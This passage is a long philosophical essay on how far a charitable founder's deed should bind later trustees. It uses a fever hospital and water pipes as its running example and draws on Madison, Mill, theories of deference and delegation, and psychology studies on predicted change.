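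This test favors the merchant. Jefferson imagined a French generation that borrowed from Genoa to eat, drink and be merry and left its children to pay. The children received nothing, so they owe nothing under Madison's principle either. But the merchant left a hospital and an endowment, and asked only that the trustees use them as she directed. The town is better off than if she had left nothing, even if it would be better off still with pipes.

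It is doubtful, though, that this creates a debt. Nobody in 1910 asked for the hospital, and a stranger who washes a parked car doesn't gain a right to tell its owner where to drive. Even if the town owes the merchant something, reducing illness might repay her. Madison assumed that only following a founder's instructions could do so, but he gave no reason. His principle is more convincing as a limit on founders, who by the same reasoning shouldn't require more than they pay for. The merchant would exceed that limit if her endowment covered half the cost of the wards and her deed required the town to pay the rest.

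Madison's case for stability rests on the interests of living people, not on any debt. A constitution that expired every nineteen years would never gain the respect that comes with age. Each renewal would breed factions, and if they couldn't agree, the country might have no government for a time. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, people would work less steadily, and the shrewd would profit at everyone else's expense. The hospital's nurses and patients could make similar complaints about a board that rethought its purpose every few years. These interests are reasons to change an old arrangement slowly and with notice, but they would protect a usurper's settled arrangements almost as well as a founder's.

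Madison saw no way out of these difficulties except to say that the living agree to old laws by not objecting to them. He argued that majority rule also depends on such tacit consent. In his view, a majority has no natural power over a minority, so people must first have agreed unanimously to majority rule. Without tacit consent, anyone born later would have to agree to it expressly on coming of age. This is a good reply to Jefferson, whose nineteen-year limit on laws depends on counting majorities. Still, silence shows consent only where an objection would have some effect, and Jefferson had explained why it often has none. Madison thought it easier to remedy this by designing governments well than to cope with laws that expired on their own.

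Unlike most citizens, who are born into that status, each trustee accepted the post after reading the deed.

### What the trustees accepted, and from whom

Accepting the post on those terms looks like a promise, and a promise still binds people who have come to think the promised act unwise. This argument is strongest against a trustee who takes the position and its standing while privately planning to spend the money on something else. But the founder is dead and can't release anyone from the promise, so it binds the trustees more tightly than it would if she were alive. The typhoid patients also never promised her anything. The trustees' promise may be a good reason for them not to divert the money on their own authority, but it doesn't prevent Parliament from changing the deed.

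Endowments also create promises to living people, as John Stuart Mill (1833) pointed out in *Corporation and Church Property*. He thought that almshouse residents had as strong a claim to their places for life as a weaver has to the cloth from his loom. Clergymen had taken their posts on the understanding that the income would last, much as army officers counted on half-pay that nobody had expressly promised them. If the State changed an endowment, it should let such people keep their incomes for life. These claims end when the people who hold them die. In 1910 they might entitle the hospital's oldest nurses to a pension, but they wouldn't protect the hospital itself.

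Property rights seem to give the founder a stronger claim. The merchant could have spent her fortune on racehorses, so surely she could give it away on conditions. The strongest objection is that an owner's control doesn't normally last for ever. Mill pointed out that English law let landowners tie up an estate for a line of descendants for only a moderate number of years after their own deaths. When a London merchant named Thelusson ordered his fortune to accumulate for two generations, Parliament passed an Act to stop anyone doing it again. Yet a founder could direct money to a public purpose for ever. Mill complained that the law therefore treated a man as unable to know how best to divide his money among his descendants thirty years ahead, but able to know how to educate children five hundred years ahead.

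The comparison is imperfect, because a perpetual family estate serves one family and a perpetual hospital serves anyone who falls ill. But someone who relies on that difference is arguing from public benefit rather than ownership.

Public benefit does give one fairly good reason to obey founders, since fewer people will give if founders are ignored. Mill thought the founders of London University would not have subscribed if they had expected Parliament or the ministers of the day to dispose of their money. How much protection donors need is a question of fact, and he offered no figures. Few donors seem likely to withhold a gift because someone might alter their plans after sixty years. Mill went further, claiming that no reasonable person who gave for the community's benefit would want his own method kept once people had found a better one. Francis may be an exception. In any case, the argument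 concerns other people's future gifts, so it gives the merchant no claim of her own. If the trustees could break her deed in secret without deterring any donors, the argument would give them no reason to keep it.

Ignoring the merchant's wishes might still wrong the merchant herself. Mill rejected this idea because he recognised duties only to living beings, present or future, whom our actions can benefit. But people seem able to be wronged without knowing it. A man whose friends mock him behind his back has lost something even if he never finds out. If so, a woman who spent her life planning a hospital may have had an interest in what became of it, and anyone who wrecks it out of spite after her death wrongs the woman she was when alive.

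It is hard to say how much this interest weighs against those of people who can still catch typhoid. Turgot's point about tombstones applies here too, because the dead greatly outnumber the living and most of them wanted something. For the trustees, it matters more that the interest depends on what she cared about. If she wanted less illness in the town, they advance her interest by laying the pipes and set it back by keeping the wards open out of loyalty. So if a founder hopes that later people will respect her interests after her death, fulfilling that hope may mean laying the pipes, even if she didn't realize it.

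### Mill's trial period

Mill thought founders should have absolute control for a limited time. In 1833 he said it should last for the founder's lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person can foresee, but he gave no number of years. He thought longer control would fix the means of a past age as well as its ends, and would turn what a man intended on one day into a rule for centuries.

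By the time Mill wrote *Endowments* (1869), he considered that argument almost won and worried about the opposite mistake. J. G. Fitch, who had investigated the abuses of charities, wanted to make it illegal to devote money to a public purpose except through a body under public control. Mill objected that this would let the majority decide which good works anyone could attempt. He gave the example of a man who was ridiculed for leaving money for a hospital to treat sick animals. Mill said that nobody in Europe had ever founded such a hospital, and that it might have taught doctors something about human disease. He argued that only a trial can show whether an idea like that works, so the State should leave each endowment alone until it has had one. He suggested fifty or a hundred years, but didn't insist on the same term for every kind of endowment.

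During the term, the State may not ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. It may intervene only to prevent a clear public mischief, and then it should stay close to what the donor wanted. Mill's example was the dole, a handout to all the poor of some place, which he thought could demoralise a whole neighbourhood. The State could spend the money on a school for children instead, so long as it still helped the sort of people the donor had in mind. After the term, the State may change the purpose partly or entirely. The new purpose must be a permanent one, so that ministers who are short of money aren't tempted to spend the fund on current expenses.

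If founders deserve obedience partly because everyone learns from their experiments, then changing the means early loses some of that knowledge. Suppose the merchant's trustees had replaced the wards with a dispensary in 1820, on a hunch. They might have been right, but nobody would have found out what a fever hospital could do. Mill's rule therefore protects some plans even from successors who know better. By 1910 the hospital would have had its full hundred years, and the State could have approved the pipes.

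The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* (1869) accepted Mill's principle but called his period "greatly too long". The reviewer argued that every free country produces some very silly bequests, and that a single generation is enough to show whether a scheme suits its time and place. Thirty to forty years seemed ample to the reviewer, and the Endowed Schools Bill, then in committee, proposed thirty.

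The reviewer is probably right about schools, since a generation of pupils is a fair test of a school. The fever hospital is harder because in 1845 many physicians still blamed foul air and nobody had mapped the typhoid cases. The people conducting a review then would have known little that the merchant hadn't, so although they could have closed a silly hospital, they couldn't have thought of the pipes. A fixed number of years is a rough substitute for the time later people need to learn something relevant, which varies greatly between projects.

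The Spectator's reviewer also described Mill as opposed to moving funds further from their original purpose than efficiency required. This is stricter than the rule Mill stated for the years after the trial, which allowed an entire change. For a founder who cares about illness and has no attachment to hospitals, the reviewer's version is better. Her successors could change the means without waiting for the original plan to fail, as they must under cy-près. It would also keep the fund working on something close to her aim, whereas Mill's own rule would have let the State of 1910 build a museum with it.

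A founder persuaded by either of them would write firm instructions for the first few decades and guidance for after that. But even a founder who has a right to be obeyed doesn't have to use it. The man who wanted gravel can let his gardener decide, and whether that is sensible depends on how much the gardener knows.

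## When to trust another's judgement over one's own

The merchant and her trustees can want exactly the same thing and still disagree about how to get it. If so, her only reason to protect her own plan is that she expects it to work better than theirs. Suppose she can also roughly estimate how often each side is right about such things, though the evidence for this will vary by project. She then needs a way to decide how much to leave to the trustees based on how reliable she thinks they are.

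### Trusting a later opinion

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, which he called Reflection, for how people should regard their own future beliefs. If a woman learns that by tomorrow evening she will think rain 25 per cent likely, she should think it 25 per cent likely now. Usually she won't know what she will think, and then her present confidence should equal the average of the levels she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states the principle roughly as this weighted average.

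The same rule can apply to other people's opinions. Suppose that in 1810 the merchant is 70 per cent sure that a fever hospital will prevent more illness than any other use of her money, and that she expects the trustees of 1910 to know for certain which use is best. By Reflection, she should think it 70 per cent likely that they will favour the hospital. Their greater knowledge gives her no reason to abandon her plan in 1810, because she can't tell which use they will favour. But it is a good reason not to make the plan permanent, since there is a 30 per cent chance that she would be binding them to the wrong use.

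Reflection fails when the later opinion is likely to be worse. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) discusses some standard examples. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and quite sure that he can drive safely, which is no reason to believe it while he is sober. Joe had sushi for breakfast today and expects to have forgotten this in a year, but he shouldn't doubt it now. In a subtler case, a traveller without a watch thinks it 50 per cent likely that her train will come, and knows that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After fifty-five minutes she will suspect that the hour has passed, and her confidence will have fallen to perhaps 40 per cent, although nothing has happened to make the train less likely.

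Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the Sirens. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a general consensus that Reflection, taken as a rule about whose beliefs have authority, doesn't apply to people who fall short of ideal reasoning. The rule therefore presumably doesn't apply to any board of trustees.

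### Information and judgement

Elga separates two kinds of deference. When he takes his weather forecaster's word, he defers to her information, because she knows everything he knows about the weather and more. He also defers to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data but draw silly conclusions from it, while a sober one may reason perfectly but not know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. If the sober forecaster thinks rain only 5 per cent likely, he should believe what he thinks she would believe if she were told about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore her.

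Elga calls an adviser an "expert" if one adopts her opinions as they stand, and a "guru" if one adopts the opinions she would have after learning what one knows and she doesn't. If the adviser's probabilities are P′ and one's extra information is X, one's probability for a claim H should be P′(H) if she is an expert and P′(H given X) if she is a guru. Joe can treat his forgetful future self as a guru, because that self would share Joe's present belief about the sushi if he had this morning's memories. Bob's midnight self doesn't qualify, because he will be drunk and more information wouldn't correct his judgement.

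Suppose the town buries its fever dead in a field above a spring in 1810, and a century later nobody remembers. The trustees plan to pipe water from the spring. However well they reason, the merchant would have grounds to doubt their plan if she knew of it. But she needn't forbid them to use the spring, because she can mention the graves in her deed, and trustees with good judgement will know what to do about them. If their judgement were poor, a note wouldn't help, and she would have more reason to restrict them.

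Successors may also have more information than the founder without reasoning any better. Since the merchant can't consult the hospital's records in 1810, it may make sense for her to leave the choice to people who reason no better than she does, or even slightly worse.

Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely to someone else's judgement. He would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. Even if a perfect adviser existed, nobody could be certain of having found one.

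### Rating a board that disagrees

A founder will therefore often have to weigh the opinions of people whose judgement she only partly trusts. Elga argues that she shouldn't count the disagreement itself against them. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same finish. One is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. Elga says it would be absurd for the first friend to conclude, after many such disagreements and without ever checking a result, that he was a much better judge than the other. Yet he could conclude this if it were reasonable each time to be 70 per cent sure that his friend was mistaken.

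His own rule uses the confidence a person would have had before thinking the question through. When she and her adviser disagree, she should think herself as likely to be right as she would have predicted for a disagreement in those circumstances. The circumstances can favour her, as when she works out her share of a modest dinner as $28 and her friend says $280. She can trust her own sum because she would have expected beforehand that an answer that looked insane to her was probably wrong.

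Other philosophers hold that whoever has in fact read the evidence correctly may keep their view when others disagree. That may be right, but a founder who has misread the evidence will usually feel just as entitled to do so.

A founder writing a deed is already in the position Elga recommends, because nobody has disagreed with her yet. The merchant can ask who would probably be right if a careful board, with a century of hospital records, came to think her remedy mistaken. In 1810 she might well answer that the board would be, even if its conclusion in 1910 would have made her furious.

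One objection to Elga's rule is that it would make people suspend judgement on everything their clever friends dispute. He replies that on political and moral questions people seldom consider their opponents equally reliable. In his example, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, even if she sets aside her own reasoning on that question.

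This lets Ann keep her convictions, but it would also let a founder dismiss anyone who had learned more than she had. A merchant who blamed foul air for fevers would hear the trustees say that typhoid travels in water, that a well can be deadly without smelling bad, and that airing the wards won't stop it. She would think them wrong each time, so the more they had learned, the less she would trust them. She would do better to judge them on something she can check without assuming either theory, such as whether last winter's deaths matched their forecast.

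### Handing over every decision

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that one person defers to another when she would rather base any decision she might face on the other's opinions than on her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The other person's beliefs replace hers, but the choice still serves her aims.

They don't use Reflection, because it can't accommodate advisers who doubt themselves. Suppose the merchant resolves to follow whichever trustee has weighed the evidence best. That trustee is the doctor, but he is only 70 per cent sure of it. Under Reflection, she must suppose that the doctor has weighed the evidence best and then adopt all his opinions. But on that supposition she is certain that he has, while he is only 70 per cent sure, so she can't share all his opinions. Reflection therefore rules out deferring to him,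 even though a little self-doubt is usually a good quality in a trustee.

The obvious repair, which resembles Elga's treatment of gurus, is for her to adopt the opinions the doctor would have if he learned that his were the ones to follow. Dorst and colleagues show that this test is too weak. They imagine an adviser who considers two possibilities and always gives 80 per cent probability to the false one. He passes the test because, if he learned that his opinions were the ones to follow, he could work out the truth from that. But anyone who let him choose their bets would lose every time.

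Dorst and colleagues settle on the condition of total trust, which concerns estimates of quantities, such as the number of typhoid cases a plan will prevent. The merchant totally trusts her trustees if, for every quantity and every amount, learning that they expect the quantity to be at least that amount would lead her to expect at least that amount too. In symbols, E(X given that their estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t, for all X and t. The main theorem is that a person is willing to hand over every possible decision to someone exactly when she totally trusts them.

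To see why total trust is necessary, suppose it fails in one place. If the merchant learned that the trustees expected the pipes to prevent at least 100 cases a year, she would expect only 80. Suppose also that the trustees must choose between the pipes and another scheme that is certain to prevent 90. For simplicity, assume their estimate for the pipes never falls between 90 and 100. They will choose the pipes whenever they expect at least 100, and when they do, she expects 80. Otherwise they will choose the other scheme and prevent 90. On average, she expects fewer than 90 if she lets them choose, but she could get 90 by ordering the other scheme herself.

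Total trust is also sufficient when there are two options. Suppose the trustees must choose between pipes and wards, and consider the number of cases the pipes would prevent minus the number the wards would prevent. If they choose the pipes, they must expect this difference to be zero or more, and since the founder totally trusts them, she will too. If they choose the wards, the same reasoning applies with the subtraction reversed. Either way, she expects their choice to do at least as well as the alternative.

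With three or more options the proof is harder, because a choice among three reveals several comparisons at once. Dorst and colleagues suppose that delegating is worse than some fixed plan. They then find, among the opinions the trustees might hold, the one that makes a fixed plan appear to have the largest advantage over delegating. Trustees who held that opinion would choose that plan anyway, so the plan would have no actual advantage. If delegating were worse, total trust would therefore require the merchant to expect an advantage that she knows doesn't exist.

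"Every possible decision" covers a great deal. People rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Even trusting someone's confidence in every single proposition isn't enough to justify trusting them with every decision. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, a person gives three possible states of the world probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent. For any one proposition, learning that her adviser was confident of it to some degree would make her at least that confident too. A gamble gains 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. She expects to lose 0.26 by taking it, but her adviser will accept it whichever of three possible opinions he turns out to hold.

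Total trust is even stricter when the successors know exactly what they think. Dorst and colleagues note that Reflection then holds after all, so the founder must be ready to adopt her successors' exact probabilities. If she learns that they are certain of something, she must become certain of it too.

### Successors who are too sure

Suppose the merchant is alive in 1910. She and the trustees agree to pipe in water, but she favours taking it from the spring and they favour the river. She is 70 per cent sure that the spring is right. She knows that the trustees pick the right source 80 per cent of the time but always feel certain.

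Suppose first that the right source ends the typhoid, which is worth 1, and the wrong one achieves nothing, which is worth 0. Her choice is worth 0.7 on average and theirs 0.8, so she should let them choose. Their certainty does no harm here, because they would pick the same source even if they were less sure.

Now suppose that the wrong source would carry disease into every house in the town, a loss of 10, and that the town can also leave its wells as they are, for 0. The trustees see a gain of 1 and no risk, so they act. Their choice is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average. Acting on the merchant's choice would be worse, at 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. But she knows she might be wrong, so she would leave the wells alone and get 0, which makes her a better judge of whether to act, even though the trustees are better at choosing a source.

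The size of the possible loss determines who should decide. In this table, trusting the right source is always worth 1, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Loss if the source is wrong | Merchant decides | Trustees decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 (does nothing) | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 (does nothing) | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (does nothing) | −1.2 |

When the loss is 3, the merchant would be too cautious to act, and the trustees' boldness is useful. When the loss is above 4, the harm from their boldness outweighs the benefit of their better choice of source. When the loss is 10, acting is worthwhile only for someone more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) sure of the source. Even if the trustees agreed with her in picking the spring, she should be only about 90 per cent sure of it, assuming that they are equally good at recognising either source and that their mistakes are independent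 of hers, so she should still leave the wells alone.

Choosing successors with a record of accuracy may not prevent this, because a single measure of accuracy can mislead. Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting someone's estimate of a quantity amounts to expecting it to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure, if one counts a wide range of measures as reasonable. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between a person's probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. The merchant's average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The trustees are exactly right 80 per cent of the time and as wrong as possible the rest, so their average is 0.20. They are slightly more accurate than she is by this measure, but they would still poison the town one time in five.

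### Trust by kind of decision

The merchant should let these trustees choose the source when the town has to use one or the other, but she should keep for herself the decision whether to act when a mistake would do serious harm. Dorst and colleagues discuss trust limited to a particular question, such as who will win an election. Both of the merchant's decisions depend on the same question, which source is right, so she also has to limit her trust by what is at stake.

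Overconfidence doesn't always call for such a limit. *Local Trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure, but one should still let her decide a bet, whatever the payoffs. A similar example from Dorst and colleagues shows how this can happen, using four equally likely cases. In one the adviser is certain that a claim is true, in another she is certain that it is false, and she is right both times. In the other two she thinks the claim is 60 per cent likely to be true, but it is true in only one of them.

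Suppose a bet on the claim costs 55p and pays £1. Someone who thinks the claim 50 per cent likely would decline. The adviser takes the bet in three of the four cases, wins 45p twice and loses 55p once, an average gain of nearly 9p per case over the four. Her overconfidence loses her a little in the middle cases, but her knowledge in the other two gains her more. The merchant's trustees are different because they feel as certain when they are wrong as when they are right.

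*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the delegation theorem to delegates whose values may also differ. The paper is about when to hand decisions to AI systems, but the mathematics would apply equally to a board. It assumes that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values. A person should then hand over every decision only if, after learning what the delegate believes and wants, she would never prefer one action to another unless the delegate did too. She also could not rank the likelihood of two events in the opposite order from the delegate.

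The requirement is so strict because a single disagreement is enough to make some decision unsafe to delegate. Suppose the merchant would still prefer the spring after learning that the trustees favoured the river. Herrmann and colleagues construct a decision in which the choice of source affects the outcome only if the trustees favour the river. If she delegates that decision, she gets the river exactly when she would want the spring, and gains nothing in any other case. The proof assumes that any two plans can be combined into a third, which follows one in some circumstances and the other in the rest. A hospital board will never face most of the decisions this assumption allows, so few founders need to trust anyone that far.

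When the range of decisions is narrower, a delegate can have quite inaccurate beliefs and still be worth using. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, a woman who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely has only one decision to make, whether to bet on it. Her delegate will put the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent, but she knows that it always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40. Whatever the price of the bet, she can't do worse by letting him decide than by deciding without his forecast. If it costs 90p to win £1, he will refuse even when rain is coming. She would have accepted if she had heard his forecast, but otherwise she would have refused too. A founder who relies on successors this timid will miss some opportunities, but will do no worse than by deciding alone.

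A founder must often delegate before she knows which decisions will arise. Herrmann and colleagues argue that she can then reasonably accept some bad decisions if she expects better results overall. This can hold even when the delegate's values differ somewhat from hers, as when people use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. In the merchant's case, the trustees gain her 0.1 on each decision where a mistake does no harm and lose her 1.2 on each decision where a mistake loses 10. If she had to delegate both kinds or neither, she should delegate only if she expected more than twelve decisions of the first kind for each one of the second.

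The founder would do better to separate dangerous decisions from the rest, if she can describe the dangerous kind in advance. Trustees who always feel certain won't think any of their decisions is dangerous. Her clause should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do, regardless of how likely the trustees think a mistake is.

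## When a founder should expect to be wrong

In 1810 the merchant can't know which remedy her trustees will prefer in 1910. But founders can sometimes guess, and they often treat the guess as a reason for stricter instructions. Suppose her lawyer suggests the clause allowing "any other means of lessening sickness", and she refuses because she is sure that a board with that power would eventually close her wards. She could instead have concluded that if diligent people with a century of hospital records would close the wards, perhaps the wards ought to close.

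### Evidence from what successors will do

Douglas, in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments* (2010), makes this point about people who oppose doing something mild because they think it will lead our descendants to do something extreme and wrong. Douglas accepts the prediction, which critics usually doubt, and argues that if our descendants really will do the extreme thing, this is some evidence that it is right. One of his examples is an American preacher who opposed freeing the slaves because black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. Later Americans were right to make that change, and the preacher's own prediction gave him a reason to doubt that it would be a bad one.

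The merchant's refusal has the same structure, with the clause as the mild step and the closure as the extreme one. Applied to her, Douglas's argument rests on three propositions:

1. If the trustees would close the wards, this is evidence that they would sincerely believe they should.
2. If they would sincerely believe it, this is evidence that they should.
3. If they should, this is evidence that she should help to bring the closure about.

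By "evidence" Douglas means only an initial reason to believe something, which may turn out to have no force.

The first proposition is the easiest to accept, though trustees might close the wards because the council bullied them or because they were tired of raising money, without asking what they ought to do. Douglas replies that people are more likely to do something if they think they should, so the act is still some evidence of the belief. The evidence is stronger when the act goes against their own interests. For example, a doctor on the board who votes to close the hospital that employs him probably believes the pipes are the better choice.

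The second proposition holds only if the trustees are better placed than the merchant to judge. As with Elga's two friends at the races, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether they are, so Douglas appeals to experience. Our descendants will have lived with the mild practice, seen its risks and benefits, and heard more arguments about it. The trustees will likewise have watched the hospital work for a hundred years.

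Experience can also corrupt people's judgement. A man who expects that one packet of cigarettes would make him a regular smoker shouldn't conclude that regular smoking is good for him, since the best explanation of his future habit is that tobacco is addictive. Power over a large endowment may be habit-forming too. Douglas accepts this objection where there are grounds for it, but he points out that most slippery slope arguments never give any. He thinks corruption is a poor explanation in some cases. If letting the police put cameras on street lamps would lead later people to keep the tapes permanently, they may simply have learned that the archive was useful. (They may also have stopped minding being watched, which is harder to classify.)

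He makes an exception for acts that are almost certainly wrong. If the merchant foresaw that her trustees would poison incurable patients to free their beds, she should conclude that something would go wrong with them. His argument is strongest when the founder is fairly unsure of her own view, as someone choosing between fever remedies in 1810 ought to be.

The third proposition fails on some theories of ethics. One theory holds that what a person should do depends on her aims at the time, and another that it depends on the norms her culture then accepts. On either theory, the merchant might be right in 1810 to prevent the wards from being closed, and the trustees right in 1910 to close them. Douglas replies that these theories make the prediction irrelevant but don't make it evidence for the founder's side. If some acts are objectively good, the prediction does count in favour of the change,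 so someone unsure which theory is true should still give it some weight.

The third proposition causes less trouble when successors share the founder's aim. If the trustees should lay pipes because pipes serve their aim of reducing illness, and the merchant shares that aim, she has the same reason to want the pipes. The theory about culture causes more trouble, because the people of 1810 and 1910 might accept different norms about how far to obey the dead. If the aims themselves have changed, she would also have to ask whether changed values can count as better.

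Douglas also assumes that evidence passes along the chain, so that if the closure is evidence of the belief, and the belief is evidence that closing is right, then the closure is evidence that closing is right. This doesn't always hold. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures:

| What happens | Number of futures | Futures in which closing is right |
|---|---|---|
| The board closes the wards because it thinks this best | 10 | 8 |
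| The board closes the wards to sell the site | 30 | 2 |
| The wards stay open | 60 | 30 |

If the merchant learns that the wards will close, the chance that the board thinks closing best rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If she learns that the board thinks closing best, the chance that closing is right rises from 40 to 80 per cent. Yet if she learns only that the wards will close, the chance that closing is right falls from 40 to 25 per cent, because most closures in this example come from greed. Douglas could answer that he promised only an initial reason, and that the facts about greed remove it. But the merchant can't tell how much weight to give her prediction until she has some idea why the wards would close.

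One might also object that the argument works equally well in reverse. If she leaves the clause out, the trustees will keep the wards open, and that should count as evidence for the wards. Douglas answers the general objection by saying that descendants who never took the mild step would lack experience of it. That answer doesn't fit the hospital very well, since trustees under a strict deed would have the same records. But they would keep the wards open because the deed required it, so their conduct would reveal little about what they believed.

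### Being wrong somewhere

A founder who can't predict any particular change may still have reason to expect that she is wrong about something. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. He begins by noting that almost every earlier society had serious moral blind spots, and that many of the people responsible were sincere. The Romans prided themselves on giving up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to suppose that we are the first generation to get everything right, especially since our parents plainly didn't.

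His other argument is about probability. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure of each of fifteen independent claims, such as that our prisons aren't a moral catastrophe and that our neglect of distant poverty isn't one. The chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. So we could be confident in each practice and still think at least one is probably terribly wrong.

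Both arguments also apply to founders. Williams is writing about moral mistakes, but he includes those that rest on false beliefs about facts, and doctors in 1810 had a long record of confident error. If the merchant's deed has fifteen independent provisions, on matters such as the site, the diet and the airing of the wards, and she is 95 per cent sure of each, she should put the probability that at least one is a mistake at 54 per cent.

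The provisions may not be independent. The site, the diet and the airing might all depend on the theory that foul air causes fever. If she is 95 per cent sure of the theory, and the provisions are right or wrong together with it, the chance of any mistake is only 5 per cent, but a mistake would ruin the whole plan. Founders often build on one big idea, so this may describe them better than fifteen separate judgements.

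Williams calls his argument "non-constructive" because it gives reason to believe there is a mistake without identifying it. A successor therefore can't use it to justify any particular change. If a trustee says "you must be wrong about something, so let us close the wards", the merchant has no more reason to doubt the wards than the diet. She could just as fairly reply that the trustees must be wrong about something too.

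If successors object to a provision, the founder has some reason to think it is mistaken, but perhaps less than they would expect. Suppose they would object to 80 per cent of her mistaken provisions and 10 per cent of her sound ones. If she was 95 per cent sure of a provision before they objected, she should now think it about 30 per cent likely to be a mistake. If they objected to only 1 per cent of sound provisions, the figure would be about 81 per cent, so a board that wants to persuade her should object rarely.

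A founder also has no safe direction to lean in. Williams observes that on many questions people can err badly either way, for instance by fighting too many foreign wars or too few. The merchant might likewise give her trustees too little power or too much. Williams recommends keeping the ability to change course, and criticises the American constitutional amendment that established Prohibition. Congress could have proposed giving the federal government power to control alcohol, but the amendment banned it outright and so bound later legislators, who would have seen how the ban worked. A deed that orders a fever hospital, when it could have given the trustees power to fight fever, is open to the same criticism. But the amendment abolishing slavery is just as hard to repeal, and few people think it should be easier. Whether rigidity is a fault depends partly on how likely later people are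 to improve on what they change.

Price (2024), in *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations*, argues that later generations will probably improve on earlier ones, at least morally. He points to the end of slavery and to how people's concern has widened from the tribe to humanity and then to animals. One worry is that any generation will see progress if it judges the past by its own standards. Price answers that modern standards are also more coherent, since Enlightenment thinkers who preached equality while excluding women and other races were contradicting themselves. That is some evidence of progress, though they could also have become consistent by giving up equality. Price's claim is also about a trend over many generations, and he says it doesn't depend on whether we are better than our grandparents, so it gives the merchant little assurance about a board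 only a century away.

### How well founders judge themselves and others

Three sets of psychological studies suggest that people misjudge how opinions and characters change. None of them tested founders, but there is no obvious reason founders would avoid the same mistakes.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) examined how much people expect to change. Most participants came through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. The gap was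 smaller among older participants but remained among those over fifty. A study of personality with 7,519 adults gave a similar result.

The mistake could be expensive. In a study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, while another would pay only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years earlier play within the next week.

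Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on people's memories of change instead of measuring it. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions of future change might be accurate. The researchers had partly met this objection for personality, using an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, the Americans' actual change scored 0.52, while the French participants' remembered change scored 0.51 and their predicted change 0.65. So people seem to remember roughly how much they changed but to underestimate how much they will change. But this compares different people who took different tests, and the researchers had no such check for values.

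The science writer Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. A person can reasonably expect to change without expecting any particular change. Suppose a woman knows that her rating of success will move by one point, but not whether it will go up or down. Her best guess at her future rating is today's rating, so she appears to predict no change. This objection weakens the study of values, which asked about each value separately. It doesn't affect a follow-up that asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". There too, people predicted less change than older people reported.

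If the finding holds, a founder who asks herself what she would want in twenty years will tend to imagine someone too much like her present self. Franklin revoked his gift for the river within a year. The merchant might assume that she would still object to the pipes in 1830, when by then she might have accepted them or lost interest in the town. Quoidbach and colleagues measured how much people changed, not whether they changed for the better, so their work gives her reason to be less sure what she will think, but no reason to prefer her future opinions to her present ones.

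People also expect others to come round to their views. In Rogers, Moore and Norton's *Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), 254 Americans gave their opinions on nine subjects, including abortion, climate change and soft drinks, and predicted how other people's opinions would move. Depending on the subject, between 64 and 91 per cent expected opinion to move towards their own. In a second study, 83 per cent of Donald Trump's supporters predicted that his support would rise within a year, compared with 23 per cent of his detractors, even though accurate forecasters could earn a bonus. A third study surveyed 824 people in four countries about political ideology. The effect appeared in China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but it wasn't statistically significant in the Netherlands.

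The effect seems to be stronger when people think their view is a matter of fact. The researchers asked some participants to write down why a sensible person might prefer their own type of phone, and others why a sensible person might prefer the rival type. Afterwards, 85 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second expected their own type to become more popular. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell whether praising one's own phone raised confidence or praising the rival lowered it.

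Rogers and colleagues also worked with a political group that sent fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses. Half the emails reported a poll with the group's candidate slightly ahead, and half a poll with him slightly behind. The emails showing him ahead brought in 145 donations, and those showing him behind brought in 196. The researchers conclude that expecting a favourable future can stop people working for it, although being ahead in a poll is quite different from expecting opponents to change their minds.

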